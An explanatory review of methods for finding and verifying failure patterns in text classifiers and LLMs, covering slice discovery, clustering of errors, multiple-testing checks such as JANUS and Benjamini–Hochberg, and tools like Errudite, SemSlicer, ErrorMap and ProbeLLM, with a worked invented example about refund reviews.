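A classifier's label might depend on whether "funny" comes before or after "sad". If the two words get the same weights in either order, the vectors are the same too. Clustering the negative reviews would then produce a group with both words at the top of its list, and so would clustering the positive ones. An auditor who compared the two lists might at least suspect that something besides the words decides the label.

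The representation drops text length because it reduces both a 20-word review and a 400-word review to five weighted tokens, scaled to the same overall magnitude. In NLI, a "not" in the premise and a "not" in the hypothesis share one entry, so a cluster built around "not" can't show that the model reads only the hypothesis. An auditor could give every word a separate entry for each sentence, but would have to suspect the problem first.

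Embeddings also lose information, though it is harder to say what. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied this with pictures of simple shapes in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained classifiers to detect squares and planted failure patterns by mislabelling training images that had a certain combination of features. All four slice discovery methods they tested were less likely to find a pattern if its definition included the square's position. Spotlight and the team's own PlaneSpot, which used the audited model's representation, were less sensitive to which features defined a pattern than Domino and Barlow, which used another model's.

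Searching a list of known properties can also miss failures whose cause isn't on the list. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), another image study, simulated one known and one unknown artifact in the same data. Splitting the images by the known artifact showed a growing difference in performance but missed a much larger difference caused by the unknown one. A discovery method found the affected groups without labels for either artifact.

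### Rare patterns and merged patterns

Plumb and colleagues had planted the patterns themselves, so they could count how many each method found. For each pattern, they took the groups in which at least 80% of the examples belonged to it. They counted the pattern as found if those groups together contained more than 80% of its examples. They then repeated the experiment with photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task is harder.

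| Method | Patterns found, simple shapes | Patterns found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even with the easier criterion, the best method missed about half of the planted patterns in photographs. All the methods did worse when a model had several failure patterns instead of one. Many of the misses on simple shapes happened because a method merged two patterns into one group. Earlier benchmarks, including the one Eyuboglu's team built for Domino, mostly used models with a single planted pattern, so their results may be too optimistic.

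Rarer patterns were also harder to find. In the photographs, every method did worse on narrow patterns such as "elephants with people" than on broad ones such as "zebras".

Clusters and slices can miss rare patterns partly because many methods have a setting that limits how small a group can be. With the 5% minimum that d'Eon and colleagues used for text, a pattern found in 1% of the examples can make up at most a fifth of a spotlight. Lowering the minimum doesn't fully solve the problem. Plumb's team found two values that worked about equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow patterns. An auditor who doesn't already know the patterns has no way to choose between those values.

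A small group can still stand out if its members are nearly identical, as the "redirect talk:" comments did in Ebert's t-SNE plot. Plumb and colleagues also saw several documented failure patterns in two-dimensional plots of image datasets. These patterns often appeared as small or oddly shaped groups that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss.

### Shortcuts that cause no errors

Eyuboglu and colleagues define slice discovery as looking only for slices on which the model does worse than elsewhere. A method that works correctly can therefore miss a shortcut that always gives the right answer in the test data, such as the one based on "nobody is".

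Searching for high loss leads auditors away from examples that the model gets right by using a shortcut, because confident, correct predictions have low loss. Clustering salience maps can still reveal these shortcuts, as it did with the ratings in film reviews, but only if the auditor includes correct predictions.

### A description can fit the group and still be wrong

When a method does return a group, someone has to work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often people get this right with groups of images. No comparable study seems to exist for text.

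The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on photos of five kinds of object, such as giraffes and broccoli. For comparison, they also drew random samples of the network's errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 images and described where they thought the network did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza".

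To check the resulting 180 hypotheses, Johnson's team searched for up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the same kind of object in general. They couldn't find enough images for 44 hypotheses, which left 136.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
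|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. About half of the hypotheses based on PlaneSpot's groups were wrong, even though students found these groups much easier to describe than random errors.

How well a description fitted its group didn't predict whether it was correct. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two methods. This is less strange than it sounds, because a good fit and a high error rate are different quantities:

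$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{property}) = \frac{P(\text{property} \mid \text{error}) \; P(\text{error})}{P(\text{property})}$$

From a group of errors, an auditor can tell how common a property is among the errors, which is the first term on the right. But the auditor wants to know how often the model errs when the property is present, which also depends on how common the property is overall. Suppose a model misses 10% of zebras, and 60% of the missed zebras are in photos with people. If 60% of all zebra photos include people, the error rate for those photos is 10%, the same as for the rest. If only 15% do, the error rate is 40%, although the errors alone look the same in both cases.

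Slice discovery methods make the problem worse because they are designed to select errors. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a model recognises 90% of zebras in photos with people. A method that returns only the 10% it misses gives the auditor a coherent group with 0% accuracy. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes this as a completeness problem: the methods aren't designed to collect every example of a concept, and models that do badly on the discovered slice often do no worse than usual on all examples of the concept.

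People also described the same group differently. Three students looked at each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot had produced and all different for 30%. An auditor working alone could therefore name the wrong property for a group with a real problem. Asking several people would at least produce more hypotheses to test.

For text, an LLM often describes the groups, but it can report patterns where there are none. In *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), models described regularities in random data. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 evaluated the regularities it had reported in 100 random cases, it rated only 52 of them valid.

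### Groups that look bad by chance

Even if an auditor measures error rates on every example with a property, a large difference may be luck, especially if the auditor has tried many properties. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check for LLM audits called JANUS:

1. Write down a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", and split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
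2. On the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between examples with and without each property.
3. Create decoys by taking a property and shuffling its yes/no values across the examples. A decoy has the same number of "yes" examples as the original, but any link with the errors is accidental.
4. Use the decoys to set a threshold, and keep the properties whose difference reaches it.
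5. Recalculate the difference on the holdout set. Report the property only if the difference has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

For a possible threshold $\tau$, the procedure estimates what share of the selected properties would be chance findings:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\, D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

Here $L$ is the number of real properties and $K$ the number of decoys, while $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ count how many of each reach the threshold. Suppose there are 10 real properties and 200 decoys, and 10 of the decoys (5%) reach the threshold. We would then expect about 0.5 of the 10 real properties to reach it by chance. If six real properties do, the estimated share of chance findings is 0.5 / 6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.

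Repantis's team first tested JANUS on a case where they knew what to expect. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions about codes in a set of linked tables, and made some questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five more. Four of those five were combinations that included the three-lookup condition, so they added little. The fifth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables.

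The researchers then used two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, where nobody knows the true patterns. SliceLine, which looks for combinations of properties with high error rates, found groups with 55–57% errors on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and groups with 85–93% errors on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none.

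In another run on LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least ten percentage points on the discovery set, but 17 of those 20 failed the holdout check. One property stood out from the decoys, but its difference shrank from 36 points to 5. Sagadeeva and Boehm's view that a minimum slice size and a human check are enough protection seems too optimistic for samples this small, because large differences on readable properties were common and mostly did not hold up.

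SliceLine's groups could still be real, because they combined two or three properties and JANUS did not test the same combinations. JANUS also misses many real patterns in small samples. In simulations of audits of these sizes, it confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be about 36 points to be confirmed in about 80% of simulations for audits the size of the MuSiQue one, and about 46 points for audits the size of the LongBench v2 one. Finding no confirmed patterns in 115 examples is therefore very weak evidence that there are no moderate ones.

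The decoys themselves added nothing over a standard correction for multiple tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It computes a p-value for each property, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the property had nothing to do with the errors. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

where $r$ is its position in the list and $q$ is the tolerated rate of false findings. The procedure selects that property and all those before it. With $q = 0.10$ and the same holdout check, it confirmed the same six patterns in the table questions and none on the benchmarks. It also gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 8.5% of audits based on LongBench v2, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using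 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate to about 4%. An auditor can reasonably use the standard correction and skip the decoys.

Automated audits of LLMs face the same risk, because an LLM can propose hypotheses faster than anyone can check them. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a separate LLM tests each hypothesis without seeing how the auditing system arrived at it, and must look for counterexamples as well as supporting evidence.

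### Patterns that change with the dataset

A holdout set usually comes from the same source as the discovery set, so a pattern can pass the check and still be specific to that source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found a clear case while studying what single neurons in BERT represent (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They fed sentences to the model, picked a neuron in its last layer, and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

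On text from the question site Quora, the sentences that neuron 221 responded to most were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone with only the Quora data could easily have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

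Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's embedding space, which have no special role in the model. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. A readable pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron stands for that concept.

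Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- **Each dataset covers a different part of the language.** The four datasets occupy largely separate regions of BERT's embedding space, so the top sentences for a neuron come from a different region each time.
- **Nearby sentences are similar.** BERT places related sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to share a topic, whatever the direction itself represents.
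- **People see patterns too readily.** Some annotators reported almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

Some patterns were real. Certain words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in all four datasets, and this happened more often than chance would explain.

The same risk arises whenever an auditor names a group, such as a cluster of errors, by reading its most typical members. Bolukbasi's team recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their experiments used BERT without training it for a particular task, but later work on an LLM suggests a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. Features that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. Simple classifiers trained on the model's ordinary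 internal vectors did better than these features on the original type of data, but their results on new types also varied widely.

LLMs now write most descriptions of sparse autoencoder features because there are too many features for people to read through. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that no correct descriptions exist to compare these with, and that other LLMs usually grade them. Their tool helps people find descriptions that leave out what the examples share, such as a word ending or a topic. It also looks for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily. Each feature in such a pair can look fine by itself, so an auditor who ranks features by error rate could see one failure pattern as two weaker ones, or overlook it.

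### Can automatic methods recover known patterns in LLMs?

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) tested this on questions that already had topic labels. The questions came from MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills, and from the maths and health questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A topic counted as a known failure pattern if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong.

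By this standard, GPT-4o had one failure pattern in MathCAMPS, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together accounted for 37.6%. The researchers hid the topic labels and tried four methods of finding these patterns:

- **Direct prompting** gives GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asks what they have in common.
- **D5** also shows the questions that the model got right and asks for the differences.
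- **IntegrAI** clusters embeddings of the questions, has an LLM describe each cluster, and refines the description with similar questions from outside the cluster.
- **Mapper graphs** divide the embeddings into overlapping clusters, merge neighbouring ones that contain many errors, and have an LLM describe the result.

Another LLM then rated how well the best description from each method matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's. The table shows some of the average scores, with the number of known patterns in brackets.

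| Method | MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo (5) | MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus (4) | MMLU maths, GPT-3.5 Turbo (5) | MMLU health, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.67 | 3.92 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.40 | 3.33 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.13 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

Stringham and colleagues consider descriptions rated 4 detailed enough to be useful, while those rated 3 often leave out something important. Most scores are below 4. Direct prompting, which uses no clustering, beat IntegrAI in five of seven comparisons and tied in one. Clustering did very well in one case, but the same method scored 1.67 on the health questions.

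These models are old, and a current LLM would probably write better descriptions. The scores also overstate every method's performance in one respect, because they measure only whether the known patterns appear somewhere in the output. A method that listed three real patterns and twenty false ones would score the same as one that listed only the three real ones.

A correct description can also be hard to apply. Stringham's team taught 20 people a set of automatically generated descriptions of GPT-3.5 Turbo's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched these questions to descriptions that didn't fit.

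### Errors outside the main groups

Even if an auditor finds all of a model's main failure patterns, some errors will fall outside them. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) measured how many errors do so in five open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used tasks where software can recognise a bad output: code that must compile, in TypeScript and MLIR (a compiler language), descriptions of molecules, and summaries that must not reveal private details.

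For each model and task, the researchers sorted the bad outputs by type of error and had GPT-5.4 mini write filters, which are short programs that each recognise one kind of mistake, such as calling an operation that doesn't exist. The table shows the lowest and highest share of bad outputs the filters caught across the five models.

| Task | Caught by the three most active filters | Caught by all filters |
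|---|---|---|
| MLIR code | 22–52% | 49–85% |
| Molecules | 17–62% | 45–74% |
| Summaries | 32–76% | 56–95% |
| TypeScript code | 0–75% | 4–99% |

The errors cluster, since three short filter programs often catch a third of them or more. But in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the top three filters caught less than half. The errors that no filter caught may also recur. A filter has to accept nearly all good outputs and work from the beginning of an output, so a recurring mistake that can't be caught under those conditions gets no filter.

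The TypeScript filters did worst on Gemma 3 12B, catching 4% of its errors. The model's code compiled 95% of the time, which left only 25 bad outputs out of 500 to learn from. Any method that groups errors has this problem with a strong model, and an auditor then needs more test examples or harder ones.

Failure patterns found in one model don't reliably catch another model's failures. On MLIR, a model's own filters caught 69% of its bad outputs on average, while filters written for other models caught 24%. The gap was smaller for summaries, at 83% and 68%, because all the models tended to leak names in similar ways.

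Common errors can also hide rarer ones. Initially, 260 of Qwen2.5 1.5B's 500 TypeScript outputs failed with the same syntax error. After the first round of filters, only seven did, but the number that failed because of an undefined name rose from 23 to 51. The researchers had classified each output by the first error the compiler reported, so some of the undefined names may have been there from the start.

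## How can the two approaches be combined and checked?

An auditor can use groups of errors to see where a model fails and choose which examples to read, then use explanations of those examples to form a hypothesis about why it fails. Neither step tests the hypothesis, so the auditor still needs to look for evidence that could prove it wrong.

### The procedure

1. **Set examples aside.** Before looking at any errors, split the labelled examples at random into a discovery set and a holdout set.
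2. **Group.** Cluster the discovery set by salience maps, internal vectors or descriptions of errors, or run a slice discovery method on it. Include correct answers if shortcuts are a concern.
3. **Read inside and outside a group.** Open several members, and also some ordinary examples from elsewhere, including similar ones that the model got right. Read whole texts, which the students who tried SAEfarer missed.
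4. **Explain both sets with the same method.** A word with a high weight inside and outside the group doesn't set the group apart. With access to the training data, training-feature attribution can suggest further words.
5. **State a hypothesis.** Word it precisely enough that another person would pick out the same examples.
6. **Collect every match.** Find all examples in the discovery set that fit the description, right and wrong, and compare their error rate with that of similar examples that don't fit.
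7. **Edit.** Change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes. Make a control edit of similar size elsewhere in the text.
8. **Confirm.** Repeat the comparison from step 6 on the holdout set, once.

Steps 5 to 7 follow three principles from *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019): error hypotheses should be defined precisely, applied to all relevant examples, and tested with counterfactual edits. Common practice was different. In ten papers that Wu and colleagues surveyed, researchers sorted between 50 and 200 errors by hand, often less than 5% of the model's errors, and did not look at correct answers. The holdout check is an addition to the three principles. It is needed because most of the large differences in the JANUS experiments shrank or vanished on new examples.

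### One hypothesis from start to finish

In this invented example, an auditor has 20,000 labelled product reviews, half of them positive, and a sentiment classifier to check. The auditor puts 10,000 of the reviews in the discovery set. A slice discovery method returns a group of 40 reviews, 36 of which the classifier got wrong. Most of them mention a refund, and "refund" has the highest weight in their salience maps. The auditor's first hypothesis is that the classifier does badly on reviews that mention a refund.

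| Reviews in the discovery set | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| The group that the method returned | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| All that mention a refund | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Negative reviews that mention a refund | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Positive reviews that mention a refund | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Positive reviews that don't | 4,900 | 364 | 7.4% |

The hypothesis fails at step 6 because the error rate for all 500 matching reviews is 8%, the same as for the whole set. The group seemed error-prone because the method had selected errors. The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues wrote convincing but wrong descriptions for the same reason.

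The ordinary reviews from step 3 suggest a better hypothesis, which is that the classifier tends to call a positive review negative if it mentions a refund. The refund reviews it got right are nearly all complaints, while those it got wrong mostly praise a shop for returning the money quickly. The error rate is 36% for positive reviews that mention a refund, compared with 7.4% for other positive reviews.

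For step 7, the auditor deletes the sentence about the refund from the 36 misclassified reviews, and the classifier then gets 24 of them right. As a control, the auditor deletes a different sentence of similar length, because some errors are close calls that almost any edit would reverse. This corrects only four. The auditor also adds "They refunded the postage the next day" to 200 positive reviews that the classifier had got right. The classifier then labels 30 of them negative, compared with four when the added sentence is about the packaging.

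The holdout set contains 90 positive reviews that mention a refund. The classifier gets 27 of them wrong, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 40%. The auditor should report the 30%, since the 36% comes from the data that suggested the hypothesis. If the holdout rate had been 9%, the auditor would have had to drop the hypothesis. If the auditor instead reworded it until it passed on the same 90 reviews, those reviews would no longer be an independent test.

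### Job titles that looked like sport

*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers who carried out the first half of such a procedure on a BERT-based classifier that sorts questions and answers from Yahoo into ten topics. The T3-Vis tool used t-SNE on the classifier's internal vectors to plot each text as a point, and the researchers filtered the plot by true label and prediction to find errors.

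Misclassified texts far from the clusters of correctly classified texts often turned out to be mislabeled, so the researchers concentrated on errors inside the clusters. They also picked texts that the model had consistently got wrong throughout training. They then read the salience maps of individual texts.

One text about available jobs in Michigan was labelled "Business & Finance", but the classifier put it under sport. The map highlighted "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player", which the text listed as job titles. Li and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes focuses on details that don't represent the overall topic. Other errors came from missing background knowledge. For instance, the model didn't identify two names in a text as those of actors, which would have pointed to entertainment.

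The case study reports no edits and no check on further texts. The description "focuses on unrepresentative details" is also too vague to use for collecting matching examples. "Business texts that mention athletes" would be precise enough for an auditor to find all of them and count the errors. The auditor could also replace "hockey player" with "electrician" to see whether the predicted topic changes.

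### A convincing group of errors in question answering

Wu and colleagues applied the later steps to a hypothesis about BiDAF, a question-answering model from before BERT. They used SQuAD, where the answer is always a phrase in a given passage. Four of the ten experts in their user study independently suspected that the model identifies the type of answer a question needs but wrongly chooses another name of that type. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it picked the composer of the 1996 arrangement.

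Their tool, Errudite, has a query language for turning such a suspicion into a rule. The rule here selected questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or date, whose passage contains others of the same type, and for which the model chose one of the wrong ones. It matched 192 errors, or 5.7% of the total, and all of them fit the hypothesis. The picture changed once the researchers included correct answers:

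| Questions | Answered exactly right |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The answer is a named entity | 80% |
| The passage also contains others of the same type | 79% |

Distractors in the passage lowered accuracy by one point. Wu and colleagues also report 88% accuracy on questions where the model's answer was of the right type. This adds little, because every correct answer is of the right type, so restricting to these questions can only remove errors.

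They then replaced the wrongly chosen name in each of the 192 passages with "#". The model answered 91 of the questions correctly, chose the same place in the text 45 times, including the "#", and gave a different wrong answer 56 times, almost always another distractor. Distractors therefore seem to contribute to many of these errors, even though they barely lower overall accuracy. A control would strengthen the evidence for a cause, because removing the model's wrong answer makes a new answer likely whatever led to the mistake.

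The user study also showed how much the wording of a hypothesis matters. Ten experts tried to recreate an error category from an earlier paper, "imprecise answer boundaries". One counted answers that were off by at most two tokens on either side, which covered 22.1% of all errors. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer, which covered 13.8%. The largest version covered 45.2%. Yet the experts rated their confidence that their versions matched the paper at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

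### Finding every match with a language model

A query can find the word "refund", but it can't find every review in which a shop handled a problem well. In a hotel review example from *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, searching for "location" found 6% of the reviews about a hotel's location, and a longer pattern with terms such as "walk" and "near" found 65%. The paper's system, SemSlicer, uses language models to look for matches instead.

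The user supplies a description such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes/no question about a text. A strong model (GPT-4 in the experiments) answers the question for eight examples. A smaller model with 11 billion parameters then answers the question for every text in the dataset, using those examples as a guide. The user can edit the question before this last step.

The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already labeled. The average F1 score was 72% for the best automatic version and 76% when a person helped with the wording. Some slices scored much lower, such as 30% for online comments that mention men. These low scores were partly due to errors in the reference labels. When the researchers read 40 supposed false matches from four low-scoring slices, they judged that 24 did belong.

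An imperfect slice can still be useful, but it blurs the result. If a share $P$ of the selected texts truly match, and the rest have the ordinary error rate, then

$$e_{\text{measured}} = P\, e_{\text{match}} + (1-P)\, e_{\text{other}}$$

In the refund example, with $P = 0.7$, the auditor would measure about 27% (0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 7.4%) instead of 36%. A real pattern looks weaker than it is but remains visible. In the experiments, seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset, and SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven.

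They also raised one false alarm. A classifier's true accuracy on hateful and harmless comments about gay people was 70.6%, but its accuracy on SemSlicer's version of the slice was 63.8%. The texts that SemSlicer wrongly added or left out can't have been typical, so the formula's assumption failed. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the matches and a sample of the texts that narrowly missed being included.

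Reading the matches can also improve the hypothesis. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realised they were actually interested in power imbalance, and a new slice with that description fitted much better.

### Diagnosing wrong answers before grouping them

An LLM's written answer often contains clues to what went wrong. ErrorMap, a method by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, uses those clues to diagnose each error.

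An LLM receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. Before it labels the error, it lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer for each item and quotes the relevant passages. One problem was to find all positive integers $a, b, c$ with $a^3+b^3+c^3=2001$. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave (1, 10, 10) as its final answer and left out the other two orders. The LLM labelled the error "Incomplete solution set", which belongs to the category "Missing Required Element".

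The researchers built the ErrorAtlas taxonomy from a sample of about a tenth of the models' failures on 35 datasets. The largest category, "Missing Required Element", accounted for 15.6% of the errors. They argue that this category has received too little research attention.

The benchmarks' own scores determine which answers count as wrong. Almost everything after that rests on the judgement of LLMs:

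- **Diagnoses.** A second LLM accepted 91% of them. But when the researchers reworded the prompt and compared 100 pairs of diagnoses by hand, a quarter of the pairs named different errors.
- **Assignment to categories.** The second LLM preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen one 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a random alternative is often easy to reject.
- **The list of categories.** A larger sample and a reworded prompt reproduced most of it, with precision and recall of 88%. A smaller model with half the original sample recovered only about half of the categories.

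Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call using LLMs to analyse LLMs' mistakes "somewhat circular", but they argue that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one.

An auditor also can't use the categories directly in step 6, because they describe wrong answers. For example, no correct answer contains an incomplete solution set, so the auditor would have no correct answers to compare the errors with. The auditor would first have to turn the category into a property of the question, such as having more than one solution, and could then collect all such questions, including those the model answered correctly, and check whether its error rate on them is unusually high.

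### Searching for failures broadly and locally

ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, starts with benchmark questions and has an LLM write new ones, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set of errors. In its broad search, the LLM is given typical examples of the questions tried so far and writes one on a different topic. In its local search, the LLM changes details of a single question, such as a name, to find out whether the failure recurs.

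ProbeLLM arranges the questions in a tree, with each new question attached to the one that prompted it. To choose between the branches $v$ below a question $u$, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of the new questions in that branch that the model got wrong, $N$ counts the new questions below a given point, and $\beta$ sets how much to favour branches with few attempts. Suppose 50 new questions lie below $u$ and $\beta$ is 0.5. A branch with 20 failures in 40 attempts scores 0.66, and one with a single failure in four attempts scores 0.74. ProbeLLM tries the second branch next because so little is known about it.

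After the search, a clustering algorithm groups the failures and leaves out those that don't fit any group. For all but the smallest clusters, an LLM then writes a description based on a few typical failures and some at the edge of the cluster. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. This automates the comparison in step 3, since a description that also fits the correctly answered questions is too broad.

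ProbeLLM found 19 clusters of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, while the failures on the original benchmarks formed four. But more clusters don't necessarily mean more real patterns. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 50% of the failures belonged to no cluster.

ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer, which the LLM can look up or compute with tools. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions in the main experiments, judged the answers and described the errors. People who checked samples of its work agreed with all the verdicts they reviewed, rated the error descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness, and found 94% of the reference answers correct.

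The remaining 6% could make up a larger share of the recorded failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the questions derived from MMLU. If 6% of those questions had wrong reference answers and the model was marked wrong on all of them, a sixth of its failures would be spurious. The 36% also does not estimate how often the model fails in use, because the search is designed to find failures. To measure a pattern's error rate, an auditor would need new questions that fit the pattern but that the search did not select.

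### Attribution graphs for more than one prompt

*ADAG* combines single-prompt attribution graphs for a set of prompts that an auditor has already grouped, such as questions about state capitals. For each prompt, it records which input tokens activated each neuron and how much that neuron contributed to each likely output.

Two neurons count as similar only if they match in both respects. With $a$ for the similarity of their inputs and $b$ for that of their outputs, where negative values count as zero, the score on one prompt is

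$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, the score is 0.18, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. ADAG averages the scores over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then groups the neurons into as many clusters as the researcher chooses.

One LLM describes each cluster. A second LLM is given only the description and predicts which tokens activate the cluster or which outputs it promotes. The description's quality score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual values. For eight clusters from the capitals task, LLM-written descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 on average and human-written ones 0.78. For the outputs, LLM-written descriptions scored 0.81 and human-written ones 0.65.

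A high score means the description summarises the measurements well, but proving that the cluster causes the behaviour takes an intervention. *ADAG* reports one for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that led Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. The method found clusters that were responsible for the behaviour and that the researchers could use to steer the model.

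In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edit the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compare the attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. Features that appear or disappear may represent knowledge about Rome or Paris. But across 500 such edits, 94% of the features in the graph after the edit counted as having appeared. To narrow these down, the researchers can keep only features that changed more than almost all features did on prompts about unedited facts, which leaves 14%.

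In the main method, a person reads published examples of what activates each feature instead of relying on labels written by an LLM. The researchers then test the selected features by changing them in the original model. Across 24 edits, activating the top 5% of the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. The two choices worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer, and choosing by influence did better after the filter. The edit also makes the graph less reliable, because the substitute model used to build it was trained on the unedited model.

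The software can pool a feature's scores over several phrasings of the same fact, but Friedman and Song did not evaluate this option. Pooling could show whether an explanation still holds when the fact is reworded. Checking whether the model handles other facts in the same way would require graphs for those facts too.

### What each method costs

| Method | Labels or reference answers | Computing | Access to the model | Work for a person |
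|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errudite, by Wu and colleagues | For the whole dataset | Language annotations, and new outputs for edited texts | Outputs | Writing queries and edits |
| SemSlicer, from *What Is Wrong with My Model?* | To measure the slice's error rate | $0.26 to $9.56 per slice of 6,000 comments | Outputs | Wording the description, checking matches |
| T3-Vis, by Li and colleagues | For the whole dataset | One projection, then a salience map per text opened | Weights | Reading texts one by one |
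| ErrorMap, by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | To identify the failures | About 7,200 LLM calls in 3 hours for ErrorAtlas | Outputs that show some reasoning | Reading categories, checking diagnoses |
| ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues | Made by an LLM with tools | Under $0.10 per question on average | Outputs | Checking questions and descriptions |
| *ADAG* | None, but prompts that share a behaviour | An attribution graph per prompt, plus LLM calls | Weights | Choosing prompts and the number of clusters |
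| Circuit-Diff, by Friedman and Song | A fact to change | One edit and two graphs per fact | Weights and a trained substitute | Reading the features' examples |

Labels are often the largest expense. Having crowd workers pick out one slice of the 6,000 comments would cost an estimated $432, at least 45 times as much as using SemSlicer. Correct answers for the holdout set can cost even more if the pattern is rare. An auditor who wants 90 matches for a pattern found in 1% of texts would have to label about 9,000 randomly chosen texts. It is cheaper to use SemSlicer to find matches in unlabelled texts, then label only those and a comparison group.

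An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can still carry out the whole procedure, using LIME or simple edits to the input for the explanations. Access to the weights allows other kinds of explanation, but the auditor still has to count the matching examples and run the holdout check.

Human reading time is harder to estimate because the papers seldom report it. The ten experts who tried Errudite found about two insights each in a 90-minute session that also included training and another task. LLMs can do much of the sorting, but someone still has to read a sample of the matches and edited texts. A few of the Errudite experts worried that automatic edits could have unintended side effects.
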